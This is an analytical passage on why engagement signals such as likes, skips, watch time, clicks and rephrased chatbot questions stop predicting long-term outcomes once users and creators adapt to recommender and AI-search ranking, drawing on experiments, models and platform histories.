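Changes of this size could easily distort a surrogate index's predictions. Suppose that in past data each extra rating was associated with six-month retention half a percentage point higher. An index built on ratings would predict retention 2.65 percentage points higher for the people told about likes than for those told about dwell time, although both groups heard the same random mix of songs. A company could accidentally cause a similar jump, for instance by adding a pop-up explaining that likes improve a user's feed.

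The results for dwell time are weaker. Someone using dwell time to communicate their tastes should stay longer on songs they like and leave the others sooner. This would make dwell times more variable but might not change the average. Variation rose among people told about dwell time and fell among those told about likes, but neither change was statistically significant (p = .06 for both). The promise of recommendations clearly shortened dwell time, however, so it still isn't a safe signal.

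In an experiment like this, people may do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't be the main explanation. First, people who read the message about dwell time used likes less, even though the message didn't mention likes. Second, the promise of recommendations changed every behaviour the researchers measured, including clicks on buttons such as "pause" and "back", even though the people who received it weren't told what the algorithm tracked and each saw only one version of the study's purpose. Third, the promise added 5.6 fast skips among people under 35 but only 1.3 among older people, who used the other buttons more instead.

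The effects of the promise are the most convincing of these findings, while the age pattern rests on a single significant difference. Under the model, the descriptions should have mattered more to people who had been promised recommendations, because someone who expects none has little reason to care what the algorithm tracks. The researchers found no strong evidence of this. They suggest that people who want better recommendations fall back on likes regardless of what they have read. Habit could also explain the result, since people who steer Spotify every day may carry on doing so in a study, or some participants may just have been following instructions.

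The experiment shows that people's beliefs about an algorithm change how much they rate, skip and listen. Its larger limitation for judging surrogates is that it didn't measure what these signals predict. It included no long-term outcome, and it doesn't show that the ratings became a worse guide to what people enjoyed.

### What people say they do

After the experiment, participants answered an open question about whether they ever "talk" to an algorithm on real platforms or "hide" things from it. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and the share it counted as describing such behaviour had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten sessions. The question also gave examples of the behaviour, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

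The answers are more useful as a list of ways a signal can be misleading. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of them. Some left a playlist running for a day or two to change their recommendations, which added listening time when nobody was listening. Several kept separate accounts or used private browsing, so one frequent user could look like several occasional ones.

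Other surveys give broadly similar figures. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users. About 60% said they took steps to shape their feed, and 28 said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025), 32 of 100 people surveyed said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Earlier research reviewed in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) also describes people using likes and hashtags to get the feed they want.

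All three surveys recruited participants from websites where people do paid online tasks, and these participants may think about algorithms more than most users do. The surveys also provide little information about how often people change their behavior, because someone who gives one insincere like a month counts the same as someone who gives fifty a day.

### Whether steering makes signals better or worse

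Platforms may benefit from these changes in behavior. People who press "like" to train a feed give the system useful information, and in the music experiment the people told about likes gave nearly twice as many ratings in five minutes as those told about dwell time. In the film example, the strategic user clicks on about 80 of every 100 recommendations instead of 50, so the service gains as well. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that if the user and the platform want the same thing and the algorithm stays fixed, the platform does at least as well with a strategic user as with a naive one. Levanon and Rosenfeld likewise find that recommenders can benefit when users adjust their profiles.

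But a like given to steer a feed can be misleading about the item itself, as with the Blink-182 song. The like helps the service choose what to play this person next, but leads to the wrong answer if the service uses it to judge how good the song is or decide what to pay the band.

Strategic data is also unreliable for predicting what users will do under a different algorithm. Suppose the film service considers hiding violent or offensive titles, which turn out to be all the horror films and the eight comedies our user dislikes. It has no record of this user clicking on a comedy, so it predicts that they won't click on anything. But once the horror films are gone, the user has no reason to ignore the two comedies they like, and clicks on both.

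Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that, under some technical conditions, such a forecast can be almost as wrong as possible when users are strategic. This can happen even if the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one and the platform can represent almost any pattern of behaviour. With naive users, the forecast gets steadily more accurate as the platform's models of users get finer. The result for strategic users describes a worst case. It establishes that the forecast fails for some user and some small change, but does not measure how often this happens in practice.

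A better model of users can even make things worse for the platform. Users may rely on convenient errors in the system's model of them, as the horror fan does. If a richer model removes those errors but produces recommendations they don't want, they have to distort their behaviour further to get a feed they like.

Ordinary A/B tests can have a similar problem. Suppose a new algorithm raises the number of likes by 10%. Cen and colleagues point out that people might like the new recommendations less and be pressing "like" more often to push the feed in another direction. The team would then be wrong to conclude, as it normally would, that people prefer the new algorithm. The same number of likes would mean different things in the two arms of the test, so surrogacy would fail.

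### Exaggerated tastes

The reassuring theorem about shared goals covers one person facing a fixed algorithm. Many systems also learn about groups, so one person's efforts to steer their own recommendations affect what others see. Haupt and colleagues show that this can do harm even when users and the platform want the same thing.

In the paper's main example, a platform shows new users a bit of everything and then settles on one type of content for each of them. Most users like mainstream videos and one type of specialised video, while a minority like mainstream videos and a different specialised type. If a minority user happens to watch some mainstream videos and none from their own niche, the platform will mistake them for a majority user and show them videos they don't like.

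They can guard against this by watching everything in their niche, including videos they dislike, or by skipping mainstream videos that they would have enjoyed. Some people in the TikTok survey described similar tactics. One watched videos in the "correct" category to the end even when they weren't interested, and took care to skip videos in the "wrong" ones. In the example, minority users do both, which is probably more than they need to do. Under that platform's rule, someone who skips everything outside their niche gets niche videos anyway, so they gain nothing by also watching the ones they dislike.

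The paper proves that when there are two groups of users, a member of the group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the others in that group stopped exaggerating. Exaggeration makes the platform overestimate how extreme the group's tastes are, so it is more likely to misclassify members who just watch what they like.

An hour of viewing can therefore indicate different levels of enjoyment in different groups. Users in the minority enjoy niche videos less than their viewing time suggests, and mainstream videos more than their skipping suggests. The majority in this example have no reason to distort their viewing, and an index fitted on all users will mostly reflect them. A team would do well to check its index separately for people with unusual tastes.

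Some users misrepresent their tastes to help others. Campaigns on TikTok, in which readers deliberately engaged with books by marginalised authors, inspired Fedorova and colleagues to model this behaviour. In their model, a recommender with limited data fails to learn tastes that few people share. Mainstream users can correct this by overrating a niche item, as long as they don't overrate it so much that they look like niche users themselves.

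In a campaign simulated with data from the book site Goodreads, mainstream readers added niche books to their shelves. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved, and overall accuracy barely changed. In the model, a platform that measures its success by engagement also gains, because the extra interactions count as engagement even though they don't reflect the participants' own tastes.

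### Feeds that take requests in words

Several large platforms have started to let people say directly what they want to see. In June 2026, Threads launched a feature that builds on an earlier tool called "Dear Algo" (Ammon News, *Social media's next evolution*, 2026). By that month, Instagram had extended its controls to the main feed (Bell, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, 2026). By October, Facebook users could add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026).

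In principle, such controls should make clicks easier to interpret. Haupt and colleagues note that users give up some enjoyment when they steer a feed through their viewing, but not when they give explicit feedback. A horror fan who can ask for fewer comedies doesn't need to ignore the two they like. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry recommend making feedback easy to give for much the same reason. If this works, users will click less strategically, and an index fitted on their older clicks will need refitting.

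The requests can also distort a short-term metric. On Threads they last one, three or seven days, according to *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article on the new tools. Someone could ask for more baseball during the week that a seven-day index covers, then go back to their usual feed long before the six-month outcome is measured.

It is unclear how many people will use these controls. In a study lasting several weeks, reported in *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025), 15 users of the social network Bluesky built feeds by describing them in words. They managed to separate what they wanted from what they tended to engage with, but it took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that people often overlook gaps in their own descriptions, and that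 participants preferred feeds based on an interview about their wishes. *PILOT* (2025) cites earlier evidence that users may choose a simpler interface over one that gives them more control. If only a few people write requests, their clicks will mean something different from everyone else's.

Creators can also try to influence users' written requests. Houghton (2026), in *Forget 'Subscribe'*, advises musicians to extend their reach by getting fans to use the new controls. A request to see more of a band may then result from a campaign, so platforms can't always take explicit feedback at face value either.

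No published field study appears to measure how well clicks, likes or viewing time predict a long-term outcome before and after users adapt in these ways. Long experiments have followed other changes, such as users learning to ignore advertisements. The music experiment suggests one way to study this. A service could tell a random group of users that likes shape their feed, without changing the algorithm. Six months later, it could compare their retention with that of users who weren't told but gave the same number of likes. The extra likes would change the feeds, so retention might really improve, but the comparison would still show whether a given number of likes predicts the same retention as before.

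## How content creators change what they make

Creators who want a better score can make better work or add tricks. Many probably do both in the same video, so it is hard to tell from the videos alone whether the metric still predicts long-term outcomes.

### Why good videos carry clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this mixture as a contest. Each creator makes one piece of content and chooses its quality $q$, which users like, and its level of tricks $g$, which users dislike. A trick could be a sensational thumbnail or an insult added to a tweet. In the simplest version,

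$$\text{engagement} = q+g,\qquad \text{cost} = q+\gamma g,\qquad \text{utility} = q-\frac{g}{t}+\alpha$$

The price $\gamma$ is below 1, so creators pay less to gain a point of engagement through tricks than through quality. A user's tolerance for tricks is $t$, and $\alpha$ is the utility they would get from a plain piece made with no effort. Users leave if they would be better off elsewhere, so the platform shows each user the most engaging piece that gives them a utility of at least zero. Creators earn money only when the platform shows their work.

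A creator who wants to climb the ranking starts with tricks, because they take less effort than quality. Once the tricks have reduced the user's utility to zero, each further trick has to come with enough extra quality to keep the user, so $q = g/t-\alpha$. Beyond that point, quality and tricks rise together, and the best-made content also carries the most clickbait. The proof assumes that all users are equally tolerant and that tricks take some effort. If tolerance varies, quality and tricks still rise together in the content aimed at any one group, but they may not across the whole platform.

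To illustrate the other results, suppose two creators compete for a recommendation worth $100, quality costs $1 a point, and viewers stay as long as a video has no more trick points than quality points ($t=1$, $\alpha=0$). If tricks cost 50 cents a point, a creator who spends $60 gets 40 points of each. If one creator's budget were predictable, the rival could spend a dollar more and win. In equilibrium, both creators therefore choose their budgets at random, with every amount from nothing to $100 equally likely. The higher spender wins, and the winning budget is $67 on average.

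| Platform ranks by | Price of a trick point | Average quality watched | Average engagement | Average utility for viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Free | 67 | 133 | 0 |
| Engagement | 50 cents | 44 | 89 | 0 |
| Engagement | 90 cents | 35 | 70 | 0 |
| Quality | Any | 67 | 67 | 67 |

When tricks for gaming a platform's metrics take more effort, the quality of content falls. Creators can't give up the tricks, because rivals who use them would rank higher, so they have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for the case where all users are equally tolerant of tricks. They suggest that platforms may get better content by publishing their metrics, since creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them.

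This advice depends on tricks staying cheaper than quality. If a trick point cost more than $1, the creators in the example would stop using tricks and average quality would return to 67. Weak enforcement therefore leads to lower quality than either strict enforcement or none.

Higher quality also doesn't guarantee that viewers are better off. Suppose a plain video made with no effort is worth 50 points to them. When the price of tricks rises from zero to 50 cents, average quality falls from 67 to 28, but average utility rises from zero to about 1. Utility rises because some winning videos now use fewer tricks than viewers would tolerate before leaving.

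With random recommendations, the same viewers would get 50 points. Creators gain nothing from tricks or quality when recommendations ignore both, so they post plain videos, which viewers enjoy. Ranking by engagement makes creators compete until nearly all of that value is gone. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are equally tolerant, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations whenever a plain piece is worth something to them. If it isn't, users end up with zero either way. The comparison also assumes that a plain piece takes no money or effort to make, which is more realistic for a tweet than for a documentary. With two groups of users, either system can be better for users, depending partly on how much the groups' tolerances differ.

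In the table, ranking by engagement produces more engagement than ranking by quality. This always holds when users are equally tolerant of tricks, but it can reverse when their tolerance differs. A video with enough tricks to attract the most tolerant viewers drives away everyone else, while a video with fewer tricks loses the most tolerant viewers to a rival. Each creator then aims at one group and spends little on quality, because a single group brings in little money, whereas ranking by quality would let one good video attract everyone.

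Immorlica and colleagues construct a case with many such groups in which quality falls towards zero and total engagement is lower than under quality ranking. The case has two creators, tricks that take no effort, and tolerances low enough that tricks alone can't make up the loss. Their numerical estimates suggest two groups may be enough.

All these results assume that users can judge a piece of content before they consume it, which is more realistic for an offensive tweet than for a misleading headline. For clickbait, Immorlica and colleagues reinterpret negative utility as the point at which a user quits the platform.

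The last column of the table is worrying for anyone who uses engagement as a surrogate. Suppose six-month retention depends on the utility viewers get from the videos. Before anyone used tricks, each extra point of engagement meant an extra point of utility. Once the platform ranks by engagement, viewers get zero utility from both the most and the least engaging videos, so engagement no longer predicts retention. But engagement still rises with quality, so an audit that asked experts to rate how well made the videos were would find nothing wrong.

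Immorlica and colleagues checked the link between quality and tricks using survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They measured tricks by how angry the author seemed, on a scale from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of favourites. The two were only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, the correlation was close to zero.

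Favourites are engagement, so the correlation may only mean that angry tweets get more reactions. Many other emotions, including pleasant ones, also correlated with more favourites, which fits this simpler explanation at least as well as it fits the model. The data are compatible with the model but offer little support for it.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook has much more detailed records of creators using anger to raise a metric. In January 2018 it announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz describe the change from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article that is now in the congressional record. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers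 then adjusted the score according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

MSI was a surrogate for two outcomes, people's well-being and whether they kept using Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said publicly that the aim was to improve well-being. The documents also describe a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, and a fear among staff that users might eventually leave.

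In tests in August 2018, the change mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users told Facebook's data scientists that their feeds had got worse. The metric may therefore have helped retention, at least in the short run, while doing less for well-being.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about what the new ranking rewarded. A BuzzFeed post about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook counted all 16,000 comments as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before multipliers. BuzzFeed was struggling to get its news videos and its articles on self-care and animals noticed. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content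 or underperform".

Political parties gave Facebook's researchers similar accounts. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

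In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a Facebook spokesperson defended the change, saying that its goal was to encourage conversations between family and friends, which research had found to be better for well-being than the alternative. The spokesperson added that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the ranking for the world's divisions, but the claim in the documents is narrower: the ranking change led parties to post more attacks. That can be true even if the change did little to divide their countries. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, came closer to conceding this claim when he told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation in some ways.

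The testimony is good evidence that publishers and parties noticed the new metric and believed it rewarded conflict, and that some of them changed their posts on purpose. It helps explain why posts changed, which statistics alone rarely do. But it doesn't reliably show how many creators changed their posts, or by how much. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and people who complain to a company aren't a random sample of its users. Some of them also had something to gain from blaming the algorithm, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018 and a party that posts attacks may not want to take responsibility for them.

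Other events could also have made posts angrier. In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, but the clashes could explain such a rise without any change in ranking. The update also changed several things at once. Shaw, who has studied its effect on news engagement, notes that it prioritized reshares from socially and ideologically closer connections, so users may have reacted differently because they were hearing from different people.

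The timing doesn't establish the cause either. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of posts by local American parties. In the first half of 2019, Republican posts got twice as many total shares as Democratic ones, although the Democrats posted more often. This shift began only towards the end of 2018. The researchers thought the algorithm might be responsible, but said it was difficult to know.

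Even a clear rise in angry content wouldn't prove that creators had adapted. A ranking system can make a feed angrier by picking the angriest posts from an unchanged supply, which is a learner-driven failure. Facebook's early tests found that a weaker weighting for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content. But those tests measured how the system distributed existing posts, so they couldn't show what publishers would have written if the weaker weighting had applied everywhere.

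### What experiments on creators have measured

Randomised experiments avoid most of these causal problems, but they tend to measure how much people post rather than what they post. In the largest, which ran for two weeks in September 2021, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of some users' tweets by 16. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) compares 1.6 million boosted users with 3.2 million others.

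Boosted users received 724 replies, retweets and favourites on average, compared with 269 in the control group. The median was eight in both groups, so a minority of users received most of the extra attention. In the two weeks after the boost ended, boosted users spent about six minutes longer on Twitter than the control group, an increase of roughly 1%.

Mummalaneni and colleagues also estimated the effect of a single extra engagement. On average, it led to 0.042 more tweets (about one for every 24 engagements) and 8.4 more seconds on the site. Most users hardly responded, but the most responsive 1% stayed over two minutes longer. The average depends heavily on the statistical method. A simpler estimate from the same experiment gives less than one second per engagement, though Mummalaneni and colleagues consider it unreliable because users varied so much in how they responded and how much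 extra engagement they got.

A team that wants to predict how creators will react to a metric should therefore look for the small group that cares most about attention. In this experiment, people in that group tended to have older accounts and more followers, but to use Twitter less regularly than others.

The experiment didn't test how well creators learn a new rule. The algorithm kept rewarding the same things and users didn't know about the boost, so they were reacting only to more feedback from their audience. Twitter also couldn't have got the same effect by boosting everyone, since multiplying every score by 16 leaves the ranking unchanged.

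More attention seems to have a bigger effect. Srinivasan (2023) studied two billion Reddit posts and a sample of TikTok posts, and found that people whose post went viral more than doubled their rate of posting for a month. Reddit and TikTok don't pay most of their users, so attention can evidently change behaviour without payment.

What users see can also affect how much content they create. Chan's *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* reports a randomised experiment in which one of the world's largest video-sharing platforms stopped recommending a set of highly popular creators to some users. Those users watched 1.34% less but uploaded 2.71% more videos. A team that judged the change by watch time alone would have rejected it, even though the extra uploads might have been worth more in the long run.

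The extra uploads came from the people whose recommendations had changed. The figures therefore don't show whether less famous creators, who presumably gained viewers, changed what they made. They also don't show whether the new videos were good. Chan's model of the trade-off suggests that platforms would often do best to recommend less popular content, but this is a calculation based on the experiment, not one of its findings.

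*Novelty in Content Creation*, a study of a social network for digital art, randomly varied the attention and recognition that users' pictures received, then used image recognition to compare the artists' later work with their earlier work. Artists who won an award went on to make more novel pictures, compared with both the winning picture and their earlier ones. Success therefore doesn't always lead creators to repeat themselves. But an artist learns little from an award for one picture about what a ranking formula rewards, while a creator who can see that cliffhangers bring viewers back on day seven has much clearer guidance about what to make.

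### Longer videos on YouTube

YouTube creators have been open about changing the length of their videos, which is easier to measure than novelty. YouTube's suggestions used to favour videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading or suggestive thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to favouring videos that increased the total time a viewer spent on the site, and viewing time rose immediately.

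When YouTube explained the switch in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, creators were already adapting to what they guessed the metric rewarded. Some had shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics might backfire, because the ranking was based on the whole viewing session, not the length of any one video.

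Later, the trend was toward longer videos. Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* quotes the comedian Cody Ko, whose usual video had grown from six or seven minutes to between 12 and 16. Ko said that the algorithm favored longer videos, but also that they had room for several advertisements in the middle.

Advertising could explain the longer videos on its own. Creators could put only one advertising break in a video shorter than ten minutes, but as many as they liked in a longer one. According to *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021), most didn't know about this rule until November 2015, when YouTube launched a tool that made it obvious. An executive at one video network told Digiday that the ideal length was now 10 to 16 minutes. That range starts where the limit on breaks ended, so creators seem to have been responding more to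 the advertising rule than to watch time.

Video length also changes for reasons unrelated to either rule. The agency Little Dot found that the average length of YouTube's most popular videos fell from about 35 minutes to 28 between December 2024 and May 2025, and attributed this to a shift in what audiences wanted (Tubefilter, 2026). Such an average can also fall when shorter videos become more popular, even if no creator changes what they make. So the trend to longer videos is at most suggestive evidence that creators adapt to watch time.

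Kerkhof's study of the advertising rule gives firmer evidence that creators change their content when the rewards change. It covers about a million videos by several thousand German YouTubers, and compares creators who switched to longer videos after November 2015 with those who didn't. Those who switched may already have cared more about money, so Kerkhof relied on differences in how close their typical video had already been to ten minutes. Being able to add more ad breaks made creators 20 percentage points less likely to make mainstream content, a drop equal to about half the original rate. The effect came from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, where the extra income probably justified the effort.

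Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers who dislike advertisements can easily switch to another channel, unless the current one offers something hard to find elsewhere. A rule about video length thus changed what the videos were about. Videos with more ad breaks also got more views but relatively fewer likes. A surrogate index that combined views and likes could have become inaccurate after such a change, even if neither signal had been the target.

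YouTube stopped relying on raw watch time. Fortune (2019) reports that YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to account for satisfaction, measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes, and that it later introduced a metric called "quality watch time".

### Pages rewritten for AI search

Creators now also write for language models, which read a set of web pages and cite some of them in an answer. Editing a page to make a model more likely to cite it is called generative engine optimisation. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated what might happen if many creators did this repeatedly. Unlike the field studies, the simulation could track both the reward and the quality of the content from round to round.

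The researchers used 20 queries from each of six domains, with five to ten documents per query. One language model ranked the documents for each query. A simple statistical model then compared the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as word count, number of headings and density of citations, and picked the five that best separated the two groups. A second language model rewrote about 29% of the lower-ranked documents, on average, to bring those five features closer to the average for the top 10%. A third, from a different company, scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated this cycle for 20 rounds without changing the ranking model.

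Gao and colleagues then asked whether documents that better fit the winning profile also had higher quality scores. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Domain | Correlation at start | After 20 rounds | Mean quality at start | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
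| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average (range 0.018 to 0.107), but stayed positive. Mean quality hardly changed in News and Debate and rose in Retail. Mean quality fell most in Books, even though the correlation fell least there. A metric can therefore become less informative about quality while the content stays about as good. The winning profile was a poor guide to quality from the start, so the ranking's accuracy had little room to fall.

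Repeated rewriting might weaken the correlation even when its goal isn't a higher ranking. To test this, the researchers ran a version of the simulation in which the model rewrote documents toward randomly chosen features. With these random targets, the correlation rose by 0.001 in Retail and 0.014 in Debate, whereas in the main simulation it fell by 0.047 and 0.065. In News it fell by 0.036 with random targets, about a third of the 0.104 fall in the main simulation. Rewriting to rank higher therefore seems to cause most of the decline, but in News some of it may come from rewriting itself.

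These differences are small compared with the noise. The random-target version used only three runs per domain, and the main simulation used five. In a further test on Debate, which changed only how the simulation chose documents for rewriting, the correlation started at 0.050 instead of 0.104, before any rewriting. That gap is nearly as large as the average fall over 20 rounds. The correlation in that test then fell to −0.049, so the finding that it stays positive may not be robust either. The decline was also uneven. In News, the correlation was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, and then dropped to 0.060.

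The simulated creators also knew fairly precisely which features the winners shared, whereas real publishers have to guess from delayed and patchy results. The rewriting model had instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing, and in a later audit 93% of its rewrites contained no fabrications and had lost no citations or quotations. A publisher whose income depends on citations might be less careful.

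The link from ranking to citation seems better supported. When the ranking model wrote answers from the same documents, a document it cited had ranked above one it didn't cite about 85% of the time. The quality scores are less certain because they came from a language model whose scores agreed only moderately with those of three human raters on a sample of 60 documents. No reader used the pages, so the simulation can't show whether people would have stopped trusting the answers or gone elsewhere.

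## Which signals from conversational assistants can shift

A user of a conversational assistant such as ChatGPT both writes requests and reacts to the answers, often in the same message. For example, "make it shorter" is an instruction and may also be a complaint about the last answer. After a few months of learning what the assistant does well, people ask differently, and their reactions may no longer mean what they did in earlier data.

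For each of six signals, the table lists the usual interpretation and a way that experience could change it. The right-hand column is guesswork except where the evidence below supports it.

| Signal | Usual reading | Possible later meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The answer was good | The answer was pleasant, on a question the user can't easily check |
| Rephrased question | The answer was bad | Asking again is cheap and sometimes gives something better |
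| Follow-up correction | The answer contained a mistake | The user sent a rough request and is filling in the rest |
| Long session | The user is engaged, or stuck | The user has handed over a bigger task |
| Abandonment | The user gave up | The user got what they needed, or no longer bothers to complain |
| Return visit | The assistant is useful | Habit, dependence or an employer's target |

### Rephrased questions

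Suppose that 20% of an assistant's answers disappoint. Users rephrase their question after 60% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones. The chance that a rephrased question follows a bad answer is then

$$\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.1}=0.60$$

Users then learn that asking again is easy and useful, and start to rephrase after 40% of good answers. The chance that a rephrase follows a bad answer falls to $0.12/(0.12+0.32)=0.27$, although users are as satisfied as before.

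A team that kept using the old figures would see rephrasing rise from 20% to 44% of answers, and would estimate that 32% of answers were bad. It might then withdraw a version that people liked. The signal also becomes less sensitive. If a new version halved the share of bad answers, rephrasing would fall by 2 percentage points under the new habits, compared with 5 under the old ones, so an A/B test would need roughly ten times as many answers to detect the improvement.

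Changes in users' habits can also make the assistant look better than it is. If users decide that rephrasing rarely helps, so they do it after only 30% of bad answers but still after 10% of good ones, the same team would estimate that 17% of answers were bad.

Researchers who mine chat logs for training data usually treat rephrasing as a complaint. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort users' later messages into praise, no feedback and four kinds of negative feedback, including rephrasing. They hand-labelled 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. From the fifth turn on, 85 of 86 user messages counted as feedback, and praise was rare.

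*WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the same collection, and found it in only about 12.8% of multi-turn conversations. In Liu and colleagues' much smaller sample, 30 of the 34 conversations had feedback in the second message alone. The gap probably comes mostly from different definitions of feedback. Liu and colleagues, for example, take a request to label a plot's y-axis to imply that the first plot fell short. But a user who always asks for a rough plot first and labels later would send the same message.

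In *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement*, Wu (2026) notes that people who reformulate a question may be unhappy with the answer or may be refining their own thinking, and that this ambiguity makes it harder to work out what users want. None of the three papers measures how often each happens or whether the balance changes with experience.

### How people rewrite prompts when models improve

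An experiment with image generators provides the best evidence that people write different prompts when a model improves. For *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people to make at least ten attempts at reproducing a picture, with a bonus for the most successful fifth. The researchers randomly gave some of them OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which.

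People with the newer model got closer to the target, by about 0.19 standard deviations. To find out why, the researchers later ran each group's prompts on both models. Let $Q(m,p)$ be the average similarity to the target when DALL-E version $m$ receives prompts that people wrote for version $p$. The improvement then splits into two parts:

$$Q(3,3)-Q(2,2)=\underbrace{Q(3,2)-Q(2,2)}_{\text{better model}}+\underbrace{Q(3,3)-Q(3,2)}_{\text{adapted prompts}}$$

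Each part accounted for about half of the gain. A team that tested the new model only on old prompts would have missed the half that came from users.

People with the better model also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and were more likely to refine their previous prompt than to start afresh. Software that counts near-repeats as rephrasing would therefore have found more apparent complaints in the group with the better pictures, much as in the invented example. However, everyone had to make ten attempts, so the experiment can't show whether people would have chosen to ask again.

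A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them. The rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage, and it often added details that the user hadn't asked for. In a deployed service, users would presumably make more corrections in response, and the team could attribute a fault in the rewriting to the model.

Text prompts seem to have become less explicit. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users chose to share. Among prompts that asked for a task, the proportion that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. The 2025 sample contained more follow-up messages, such as "Try again", but the proportion also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

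When a user pastes in an essay without an instruction, the assistant has to guess what they want. If it guesses wrong, the user's next message may only supply the missing instruction, but a log would record it as a correction. The two samples don't show that any individual became less explicit, because they came from different people and the kinds of conversations people share may also have changed. The results may differ from the image experiment's because participants there could earn a bonus by getting the details right.

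The share of requests containing polite words also fell, from 16.2% to 10.9%. Methods like the one in *WildFeedback* count "thank you" as a sign of satisfaction, so any fall in measured satisfaction could be partly due to users becoming less polite.

Individual users seem to settle into habits quickly. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users and found that their phrasing of requests settled within three to five sessions, even as they brought new tasks. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. This compares phrasing before and after the switch, so ordinary change over time may explain part of the difference. Still, a team should probably watch for changes in its signals after a model launch or an influx of new users, rather than assume they drift slowly.

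Old prompting habits can also become a disadvantage when a model is upgraded. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) found that on Python tasks, elaborate prompting techniques helped newer GPT models less and sometimes made their code worse, though Qwen models still benefited from some. After an upgrade, someone who keeps using an old template may therefore need more follow-ups, even if newcomers need fewer.

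### Corrections, long sessions and silence

A user's correction may be better evidence of what they now want than of a fault in the answer. Liu and colleagues used a reward model, a program that scores answers, to compare an assistant's replies before and after a complaint. In chats from a site where people test models, the later reply won 58% of comparisons when the reward model was given the complaint, but 25% when it wasn't. Complaints may often add a wish missing from the original request. The later reply may also contain only the corrected part, which would look incomplete on its own.

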